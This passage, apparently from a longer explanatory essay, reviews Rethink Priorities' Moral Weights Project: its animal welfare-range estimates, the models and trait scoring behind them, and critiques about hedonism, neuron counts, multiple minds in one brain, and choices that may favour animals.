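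Duffy ran eight such models. Some formulas leave the sum as it is, one cubes it, and another divides the traits tied to pleasure and pain by the cognitive ones. Under the "undiluted experience" model, animals with less cognition can have larger ranges than humans because they can't reason their feelings away, as when a pet panics while its owner packs for a trip. Rethink Priorities left out several other models, including an Equality Model that gives every species the human range, because critics could accuse it of biasing the results in favour of animals.

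The final figures give equal weight to the eight models and to a ninth, which sets the welfare range equal to the animal's neuron count divided by a human's. Averaging limits how far any one model can lower the mean. Even a 20% credence in welfare ranges of zero would cut the mean by only a fifth. The team noted in a reply under *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* that such a credence would not cut the estimates tenfold.

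A separate simulation estimates the probability of sentience. Three researchers at Rethink Priorities had published probabilities for various animals in 2019, and Duffy used these as a starting point. The probability goes up if an animal shows more of the relevant traits than humans show in unconscious processing, and down if it shows fewer. The formula keeps the result close to the starting point, so the choice of starting point matters a great deal. Carp and salmon were not on the 2019 list, so the team gave them the figures for crabs. Silkworms got the figures for earthworms.

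### The estimates

The published figures already include the probability of sentience and the CFF adjustment. The means in the last column come from Duffy's document, whose medians differ slightly from the published ones.

| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | 0.484 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 0.326 |
| Octopuses | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 | 0.349 |
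| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 | 0.175 |
| Bees | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 | 0.148 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 | 0.136 |
| Crayfish | 0 | 0.038 | 0.491 | 0.119 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 | 0.190 |
| Crabs | 0 | 0.023 | 0.414 | 0.093 |
| Black soldier flies | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 | 0.044 |
| Silkworms | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 | 0.018 |

For shrimp, Duffy's mean is 0.19 and the median only 0.029. Most of the simulated values are small, but a few are above the human range, probably because of the undiluted experience model, and these pull up the mean. Rethink Priorities published medians, but a funder who wants to maximise expected welfare, as the project's utilitarian assumption requires, should use the mean, which for shrimp is more than six times as high. However, this mean depends heavily on the upper tail of one speculative model.

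A forum reader noticed another problem with the medians. Duffy multiplies each simulated range by the probability of sentience, but one could instead count the range as zero in each simulation where the animal is not sentient. The mean would be the same. But carp have a mean probability of sentience of 0.453, so more than half of their results would be zero, which would make their median zero. The median would also be zero for every species below octopuses in the table.

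The intervals are wide, and those for pigs and chickens overlap almost completely, but a funder can still know something about which species has the larger welfare range. If one model is right for all species, the errors for pigs and chickens will tend to go in the same direction. The neuron-count model produces the low ends for both species, so it makes little sense to pair a pig's lowest figure with a chicken's highest.

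Rethink Priorities calls the figures placeholders and puts more trust in some rougher judgments, all of which assume hedonism and that the animals are sentient. It gives a credence of 0.7 that none of the four vertebrates (pigs, chickens, carp and salmon) has more than double the welfare range of another. It gives 0.65 that the welfare ranges of humans and these vertebrates are within a factor of ten of each other, and 0.6 that those of the invertebrates are within a factor of 100 of the vertebrates'. The team reasons that many impressive human abilities have precursors in other animals, and that these abilities seem to add more variety than intensity to our feelings.

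The team expects carp to have a welfare range within a factor of two of pigs', although the published medians are almost six times apart. It mostly attributes this difference to a lack of research on fish, but the probability of sentience also matters. Dividing each mean range by the mean probability of sentience gives a rough figure for an animal that *is* sentient: 0.52 for pigs, 0.39 for carp and 0.37 for chickens. On this measure, the whole gap between the published estimates for carp and chickens comes from the team's use of crabs' probability of sentience for fish.

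### Why 0.332 doesn't make three chickens equal to one person

A welfare range covers a single moment, and people live much longer than chickens. Given this, one reader of the estimates post asked whether a person was worth about 50 chickens. Fischer said yes, if the reader accepted the project's assumptions and ignored all indirect effects of helping humans or animals.

Even then, the answer would concern what chickens *could* feel. Another reader pointed out, and Fischer agreed, that if most chickens have lives worse than nothing, preventing the birth of a chicken does good while preventing the birth of a happy person does harm, so the exchange rate would be negative. The 0.332 estimate also takes the welfare range a chicken would have if sentient and lowers it to account for the chance that it isn't. Someone who is sure that chickens are sentient should therefore use a somewhat higher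 number, and a sceptic a lower one. Rethink Priorities thinks there is no good argument for putting the chance of sentience below 30% for the vertebrates or 1% for the invertebrates.

### Gaps in the evidence, coarse traits and bees above salmon

Animals that scientists have studied less get lower scores, because an unknown trait counts as absent. Rethink Priorities defends this as cautious, since it works against animals. Oddly, a study suggesting that shrimp lack a trait previously marked "unknown" would raise their score. A "likely no" counts as present in about one run in eight and a "lean no" in about three in eight, while an "unknown" never does.

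Critics have also objected that the estimates are probably too high because the review found implausibly few negative results. Rethink Priorities calls this a good objection and says a discount of 25–50% might make sense, but not one of 90%. This seems to concede too much about the unknown traits. They already count as absent, so confirming their absence couldn't lower any animal's score. A discount makes more sense if the "yes" grades are too generous, which could easily be true if journals prefer positive results.

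The scoring also ignores how developed a trait is. If there were ten levels of reversal learning and shrimp reached only the second, they would still get full credit for the trait. Rethink Priorities replies that the literature rarely gives a way to score degrees, and that any attempt to measure how much better human parental care is than a hen's would probably introduce a bias towards humans. Even so, since humans get full credit on every trait, giving animals full credit for partial abilities will usually make their welfare ranges too large.

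Many readers could not believe that bees have a larger welfare range than salmon. Rethink Priorities also finds this implausible, but answers that bees are impressive, that people may be biased towards vertebrates, that the two intervals overlap heavily, and that it knows no non-arbitrary way to adjust the scores. A forum reader pointed out that part of the difference comes from the 2019 list of sentience figures, which had none for salmon. The salmon estimate used the figures for crabs instead, with a median of 0.311, while the bee estimate used those for bees, with a median of 0.406.

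According to *Two critiques of Rethink Priorities' Moral Weights Project*, the method also counts the same evidence several times. A pig gets separate credit for behaviour resembling fear, anxiety, panic and depression, and for flexible self-protection, though an animal with one of these traits is likely to have the others. Counting those five as one would only lower the score of an animal with 30 of 46 traits from 0.65 to 0.62 (26 of 42), but the number of traits makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Rethink Priorities built a model that grouped related traits, but left it out of the final estimates because it needed further assumptions.

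### Larvae and adult insects

Insect farms kill most of their animals as larvae, so in the last post of the sequence the team applied the method to different stages of insect life. The silkworms in the estimates are larvae, and their median of 0.002 is far below the 0.013 for black soldier flies. Most of that gap comes from the team's use of earthworm sentience figures as the starting point for silkworms, rather than from the insects' traits. Dividing the means by the probabilities of sentience, as above, puts silkworms higher, at about 0.22 compared with 0.15 for the flies. Fischer had included larvae mainly to see what the models would imply, and the 2024 book has no estimates for them.

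### The book's figures

The book keeps the trait scoring from the posts but uses a shorter list of species and a different mix of models. Instead of weighting nine models equally, it gives 60% of the weight to a count of traits, 30% to neuron counts and related brain measures, and 10% to the Equality Model, which the team had left out of the earlier estimates. A hypothetical animal with half the traits and a tiny brain would get 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4 before the adjustment for sentience; with none of the traits, it would still get 0.1.

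| Species | Mean in Duffy's document | Mean in the book |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.484 | 0.44 |
| Chickens | 0.326 | 0.40 |
| Octopuses | 0.349 | 0.27 |
| Carp | 0.175 | 0.24 |
| Shrimp | 0.190 | 0.27 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.044 | 0.073 |

The means changed by less than a factor of two between the sequence and the book. But most people quote the sequence's medians, and the book's medians are close to its means. Anyone who used the sequence's median of 0.031 for shrimp would now have a figure almost nine times as high. Fischer has said that the team now stands behind only what it published in the book, and that people should focus on the orders of magnitude rather than the exact numbers.

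### Brobin's critique and Fischer's answer

James Brobin's *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* (2026) argues that effective altruists trust the welfare ranges too much. Brobin describes three models and 48 traits, which is the version in the book, not the sequence. The objections include the ones about unknowns and degrees. For instance, shrimp and bonobos both count as "social", though bonobos surely have far more complex social lives.

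Brobin also thinks the result depends on the number of traits listed. With 5,000 traits instead of 48, cognitively sophisticated animals would probably score higher relative to other animals, because they have many more narrow abilities. A hedonist can answer that most of those abilities, such as doing long division, don't affect how intense a feeling can get. But then the team has to know which traits do, and Brobin notes that nearly all of the 48 are controversial. Someone who thinks traits multiply each other's effects could also apply an exponential formula to the same data and get very different ranges.

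Fischer agreed with all these limitations in a reply under Brobin's post, and added that the errors go in both directions. Correcting for the lack of research would raise the figures for fish and flies, and scoring traits by degree would lower them. Fischer called the models "toy models" that nobody should trust on their own. Fischer thinks they make sense only alongside the general argument that hedonism makes large differences between species unlikely, and a policy of minimising unjustified differences, under which someone who thinks a bee feels far less than a human has to give a reason.

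This puts the disagreement outside the simulations. A simple count of traits can hardly produce a very large difference between species. With 48 equally weighted traits, a sentient animal with only one of them would still score 1/48, or about 0.02. Cubing that score gives about 1 in 110,000. So the finding that species are within a few orders of magnitude of each other depends heavily on the decision to add traits up, and the case for that decision is Fischer's default. Critics who think that a fly's tiny brain is itself a good reason to expect much weaker feelings will reject that default, and a longer or better list of traits wouldn't change their minds. Fischer accepts that confidence in the estimates should be low, but thinks the same is true of the alternatives.

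## The arguments over hedonism, neuron counts, multiple minds and surprising results

Critics have offered several reasons to depart from Fischer's default view that species have similar welfare ranges. Some say that welfare consists of more than feelings, or that larger brains feel more. Others suggest that a large brain may hold more than one mind, and many people find the results too strange to believe. Rethink Priorities answers all of these objections in the project's posts, some better than others.

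### Tortured Tim

According to an objective list theory, friendship, knowledge and meaningful work make a life better whether or not the person enjoys them. Chickens can feel pleasure but probably can't do meaningful work, so this kind of theory should widen the gap between chickens and humans. In the Rethink Priorities post *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates*, Fischer estimates how much wider the gap gets. The post uses an objective list theory because it should produce about the largest differences of any theory that many people find plausible.

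The argument is about a man called Tortured Tim, who is in extreme physical pain but still has friends, a partner, knowledge and skills. Fischer claims these goods can't raise Tim's welfare above the neutral point. If they could, it would be in Tim's interest to live an extra day under torture, and Fischer thinks it obviously wouldn't be.

Suppose Tim's feelings alone can take his welfare from −50 to 50, a hedonic range of 100. Torture puts him at −50. If his welfare is still below zero after counting his other goods, those goods add less than 50, so his whole range is less than 150.

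Fischer then loosens the limit in two ways. First, torture may destroy some non-hedonic goods, such as autonomy. If there are ten such goods of equal value and Tim keeps only five, those five add less than 50, so all ten could add up to 100. Second, there may be non-hedonic bads, such as being violated. If they are as large as the goods, they add another 100 at the bottom of the welfare range.

| Factor | Whole range | What it assumes |
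|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −50 to 100 | Tim keeps all his non-hedonic goods under torture |
| 2 | −50 to 150 | He keeps half of them, and all are worth the same |
| 3 | −150 to 150 | Non-hedonic bads are as large as non-hedonic goods |

Suppose a chicken has a hedonic range of 10 to a human's 100, or 0.1 of the human range. If the human range triples to 300 and the chicken's stays the same, the chicken's share falls to 10 ÷ 300, or about 0.03. This is the extreme case, since a chicken that could have some of the other goods would lose less. To be cautious, Rethink Priorities allows for a tenfold change, which would reduce the chicken's share to 0.01. This limit covers only the effect of switching theories, so chickens could still have much weaker feelings than humans.

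All three factors assume that the hedonic range is symmetrical. If Tim's feelings ran from −90 to 10, his goods could add up to 90 without lifting him above zero, and the factors would become 1.9, 2.8 and 4.6, still well within the tenfold limit.

The step to 3 has a bigger gap. If torture is bad for Tim apart from the pain, that extra badness helps keep him below zero, so his goods may be worth more than the argument allows. If each good and each bad is worth *x*, and Tim has five goods and one bad, he stays below zero as long as 5*x* < 50 + *x*, so *x* can be up to 12.5 and the factor up to 3.5. With four bads the factor can reach 11, and with five the argument sets no limit. To avoid this, we have to judge that Tim's goods couldn't outweigh the pain by itself, which is difficult because it is hard to imagine torture without everything else that is bad about it.

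Not everyone shares the judgement about Tim. When Fischer put the case to committed objective list theorists, they answered that Tim's life is well worth living even under torture. Fischer suspects them of confusing a meaningful life with one that is good for the person living it. A forum reader described a polar explorer with terrible frostbite who is among his oldest friends, about to marry his high-school sweetheart and keeping a promise to his grandfather. The reader thought this man's welfare could well be above neutral. Fischer found the example persuasive at first, but not after imagining the explorer shivering uncontrollably with his muscles in spasm. If the explorer is only just above neutral, the goods in his life outweigh his pain only slightly, so the limit hardly changes.

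Another reader raised the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user nothing but bliss. Many people would rather have an ordinary life, which suggests that non-hedonic goods matter a great deal. Fischer replied that a factor of 3 can explain this preference. If feelings run from −100 to 100 and total welfare from −300 to 300, the machine provides 100, while a life with mild pleasure (25) and half the other goods (100) provides 125. The reader pointed out that the factor needed depends on how many of the possible goods such a life contains. If it has only a tenth of them and is still better than the machine, that tenth is worth more than 75 and all of them together more than 750, so the factor is at least 8.5. With a twentieth, it is at least 16. The tenfold limit is therefore reasonable for someone who agrees with Fischer about Tim, but people who strongly prefer an ordinary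 life to the machine have grounds for a higher one.

Hedonism also limits which comparisons anyone can make. Fischer calls comparisons with AI systems "basically intractable" under hedonism for now, because we have no reason to think that any state of an AI system is of the same type as a state of a biological organism.

### Counting neurons

Several writers, including Scott Alexander and the philosopher William MacAskill, have suggested neuron counts as a rough guide to moral weight. Neurons can be counted, at least in principle, and the counts roughly match many people's sense of which animals matter more. A human has about 86 billion neurons, about 390 times as many as a chicken, which has about 220 million.

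In *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, Adam Shriver gives an example in which a funder can raise the welfare of either 10 people or 5,000 chickens by two points each. The people gain 20 points. Shriver multiplies the chickens' gain by 0.002564, which counts each chicken as about a 390th of a person, gets 12.82 and concludes that helping the people is better. But 5,000 × 2 × 0.002564 is 25.64, so helping the chickens is better by this weighting.

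Hardly anyone had explained why the number of neurons should matter, so Shriver reconstructed three arguments. One is that more neurons make an animal more intelligent, and more intelligent animals have more moral weight. Shriver doubts both claims. A brain's capacity to process information also depends on how its neurons connect, how far apart they are and how soon they can fire again. And most people wouldn't dismiss a child's pain because the child scores lower on an intelligence test. Intelligence may even reduce pain, as Schukraft had also suggested.

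A more direct argument is that extra neurons produce more feeling. Shriver replies that studies of human brains conflict. One found that people who were more sensitive to pain had a thicker cortex in one region, while others linked more pain to less brain volume. After hundreds of imaging experiments, neuroscientists still can't reliably identify pain from a scan, and the pattern of activity seems to matter more than the number of active neurons. However, these studies only compare people, and Shriver acknowledges that differences within a species are generally small compared with those between species. The studies don't support the idea that extra neurons add feeling, but they are also weak evidence against it.

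Finally, each ability that matters for welfare needs some minimum number of neurons, so an animal with more neurons may have more of these abilities. Shriver accepts this minimum but points out that bees have small brains and still show flexible thinking and even play. Testing for the abilities themselves is better when someone has done the tests. For the many traits that nobody has studied in shrimp, a guess informed by neuron counts might be better than the project's rule of treating them as absent.

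In the summary post for Rethink Priorities, Shriver recommends using neuron counts as one factor among many. The project gave them one-ninth of the weight, and Duffy calculated the estimates with and without them. Adding them lowered the chicken's median only from 0.368 to 0.327, but lowered its 5th percentile from 0.086 to 0.002. The neuron model's estimate for chickens is about 0.0024, and the model supplies 11% of the simulated values, which is enough to fill the bottom 5%. The median changes little because averaging limits the effect of any one model. A funder would have to give neuron counts about 91% of the weight to cut the chicken's mean tenfold.

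### How many minds are in a brain

A brain might also contain parts with experiences of their own, which the person can't notice or report. Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, call this the Conscious Subsystems Hypothesis and set out an argument for it with two premises:

1. Some parts of a brain would be conscious if they operated alone.
2. A part that would be conscious alone is also conscious inside a larger conscious system.

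The second premise draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which a billion people use radios to imitate the workings of one brain. If the whole system is conscious, it is a mind made of other minds, because the people in it remain conscious. Block thought this absurd and used the example against theories that imply it, but some philosophers accept it. Supporters of the first premise appeal to theories whose conditions for consciousness seem easy to meet. In global workspace theory, for example, a mental state is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of its parts, and a small part of the brain might broadcast to its own parts in the same way.

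If there is one mind for every 220 million neurons, a chicken has one and a human has about 400. A human who seems to be in as much pain as a chicken might then contain 400 times as much pain. Someone with a credence of only 0.2 in each of the two premises should still expect a human brain to contain about 17 minds (0.04 × 400 + 0.96 × 1).

Fischer and colleagues don't recommend acting on this. If human brains contain many small minds, chicken brains should too, and the ratio between them would still be only about 400. The lowest estimate for cage-free campaigns is 5,000 times as much good per dollar under equal weights. If that estimate were ten times too high, the corrected figure of 500 would still narrowly exceed 400. Theories on which small groups of neurons are conscious also make it more likely that mites and insects are conscious, and about 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any moment.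 Someone who takes the hypothesis seriously may therefore have more reason to spend on invertebrates than on people.

They also doubt the first premise. Many scientific theories of consciousness describe what happens in human brains when people report an experience, but don't explain why the experience exists. These theories therefore give little reason to think that a cluster of neurons with similar activity is conscious when it can't report anything. The number of neurons isn't sufficient either. A human brain has over 400,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's, but the fly's neurons evolved to run a whole animal, while a cluster of the same size in a human brain evolved to do a small part of a larger job.

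In a comment on the post, Luke Roelofs gave an example that doesn't rely on theory. People who have lost one hemisphere can still report that they are conscious, so one hemisphere together with the midbrain can apparently support consciousness. An intact brain would contain two such systems, overlapping at the midbrain, and if subsystems can overlap, there may be no definite number of them. Roelofs broadly agreed that the hypothesis isn't firmly established. The example does little to raise the weight of humans relative to chickens, because chickens also have two hemispheres.

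Having more than one mind would instead raise an octopus's moral weight. The connections between an octopus's brain and its arms are sparse, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has suggested that we should at least consider whether it has one self for the brain and one for each arm. If all nine could suffer, helping an octopus might do up to nine times as much good. Joe Gottlieb, who wrote the project's report on this question, assumes one subject per animal unless there is good evidence for more. That evidence would have to show that the arms have minds, and that these minds are conscious and can feel good or bad.

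Some evidence suggests that octopus arms have simple minds, since they store their own movement routines and can still grasp after amputation. Gottlieb finds no evidence that they are conscious. In one experiment, octopuses groomed the spot where a researcher had injected acid and stopped when given a local anaesthetic. This suggests that octopuses feel pain, but the researcher thought the central brain, not the arm, processed the injury. An amputated arm flinches from a pin, but so do the legs of people with complete spinal cord injuries, who feel nothing there.

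Gottlieb's credence that octopuses normally house nine subjects is at most 0.025, and his credence that they do so only in rare situations, such as after losing all their arms, is 0.035. For people who have had the main connection between their brain hemispheres cut, he gives a credence of up to 0.1 that they house more than one subject. A credence of 0.025 in nine subjects implies an expected 0.975 × 1 + 0.025 × 9 = 1.2 subjects per octopus. Even if each arm had as wide a welfare range as the central brain, this would raise the octopus estimate by only 20%, which is tiny compared with the uncertainty already in it.

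### Rejecting a result because it is surprising

The Equality Result is the hypothetical finding that chickens and humans have roughly the same welfare range. People who would reject it often object to the project's actual figures for the same reasons. Fischer's *Don’t Balk at Animal-friendly Results* discusses three grounds for rejecting the Equality Result.

The first is that, given utilitarianism, equality would probably require a massive shift of money towards animals. Fischer blames utilitarianism for this, because there are so many animals that it has drastic implications even if they have much smaller welfare ranges. A utilitarian could reply that we should reject the Equality Result, since utilitarianism has good support and the result doesn't. But part of the support for utilitarianism is that it fits our moral intuitions, and it may fit them only if animals have small ranges. Fischer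 also thinks moral consequences are the wrong kind of evidence, since we wouldn't deny that people are dying of preventable diseases just because we might then have to help them.

That comparison is a bit too simple. Researchers can't measure a chicken's worst pain the way they can count deaths, and the project's figures depend on debatable choices about how to score and add up traits. A very strange result is a fair reason to check those choices again, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong.

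Someone might instead reject equality because they reject hedonism. Fischer accepts this, but thinks Tim's case shows that rejecting hedonism makes only a modest difference. Some alternatives to hedonism even favour equality. If faring well means meeting the standards of one's own species, or satisfying a large share of one's desires, a chicken may be able to fare as well as a person.

A hedonist might find it implausible that a chicken can suffer as intensely as a human. Fischer answers that this intuition is uncalibrated. Forecasters learn how far to trust their hunches by seeing what happens, but nobody has found out whether a hunch about a chicken's pain was right. People may also mistake the greater variety of human feelings for greater intensity, or conclude that chickens feel less because it is hard to imagine being one. In an experiment by Bratanova and colleagues, participants who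 read that people hunt a certain marsupial for food thought it less likely to be able to suffer than other participants did.

### Finer gradations or stronger feelings

Fischer also argues that equality shouldn't surprise hedonists, because it fits the theories of feelings behind the project's choice of traits. If feelings help animals rank their options, an animal may need only enough levels of feeling to rank the options it can hold in mind at once, which may be as few as four even for humans. If feelings help animals learn, chickens may need stronger feelings than humans do, because chickens can't reason about avoiding future pain.

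Feelings may also represent threats and opportunities, and a more sophisticated animal could represent these in more detail. Under what Fischer calls the compression hypothesis, one animal might distinguish 99 grades of pain below the worst and another only 3, but the worst pain is equally bad for both. Under the rival expansion hypothesis, the more sophisticated animal can also feel worse pain.

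*The acuity problem*, a forum post from August 2026, imagines an ant with only two levels of pain. The threat of drowning bothers it no more than mild hunger does, so it risks its life for a leaf in a puddle. Evolution could solve this by adding a level between the two or a stronger one above them. The ant would make better choices either way, so we can't tell from its choices whether its worst pain has become worse. *The acuity problem* argues that most of the evidence in comparisons between species has this problem.

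This helps Fischer against people who are sure that chickens feel less, but it also weakens the project's own estimates. In the simulations, a trait such as reversal learning counts towards a wider range, though it may only be evidence of finer gradations. It doesn't make equality the right default either, because having no idea how intensity grows with complexity is different from knowing that it doesn't grow. Under one set of assumptions the author cites, funders should help farmed insects before chickens if chickens' welfare range is less than about 8.5 times as wide as insects'.

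### Which intuitions to trust

In one forum reply, Fischer tells readers to "basically ignore" their prior beliefs about animals' welfare ranges. These beliefs are uncalibrated and biased, and they are probably about something else, such as how much the reader cares about chickens. Fischer does give intuitions some weight in moral reasoning, so relying on an intuition about Tim, the tortured man, isn't inconsistent. Most of us know something about pain and friendship, and eating chickens can't bias our judgement of Tim.

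But nobody can calibrate the judgement about Tim either, because no later discovery will show who was right about how much friendship and knowledge count against torture. Fischer says that objective list theorists who disagree are thinking about meaning rather than welfare, and finds much the same mistake in people's intuitions about chickens. If people confuse one question with another so easily, we should also be less confident in the judgement about Tim and in the tenfold limit that depends on it.

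### Four choices that favoured animals

*Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?*, written by the head of an organisation that helps people, argued in 2024 that the project had favoured animals at four points.

| Choice | How far a different choice might lower the estimates |
|---|---|
| A team with no known sceptics about animals' moral weight | No figure |
| Assuming hedonism | 1.5 to 10 times |
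| Giving neuron counts little weight | 1.5 to 5 times |
| Giving animals full credit for human-like behaviour | 2 to 10 times (a guess) |

The critic thought that different choices could together make the estimates 5 to 500 times lower, which would put the median for chickens between about 0.07 and 0.0007. The critic didn't claim that any of the project's choices was wrong, but Fischer replied that this is the question that matters. To change the result, someone would need, for example, to show that neuron counts are a good guide to the intensity of pain or find a principled way to discount animals' behaviour.

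Fischer also named three choices that disadvantaged animals. The team gave them no credit for senses that humans lack, such as detecting magnetic fields, and it scored unknown traits as absent. It also gave considerable weight to features of the brain that, in its view, implied implausibly large differences between species. The critic doubted that any of these choices would change the results more than twofold. In the third, the team also relied on its own sense of what is plausible, which is hard to reconcile with telling readers to ignore theirs, unless the evolutionary arguments are enough to support that judgment.

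The critic's highest figures are hard to reach. Neuron counts would need about 80% of the weight to make the chicken estimate five times lower, and the factor of 10 for hedonism is already Fischer's cautious limit. But the critic is right that discounts multiply. Fischer plays down the choice of welfare theory because it is unlikely to change a funder's decision on its own, but several such discounts together might. Worrying about bias is also fair when so many choices depend on judgement. Fischer, who had spent much of the previous 12 years working on animal issues, admits to not being above motivated reasoning. Still, even if we cut the chicken's median by the full factor of 500, Karnofsky's 2016 figure implies that cage-free campaigns would do about seven times as much good per dollar as the top health charities.
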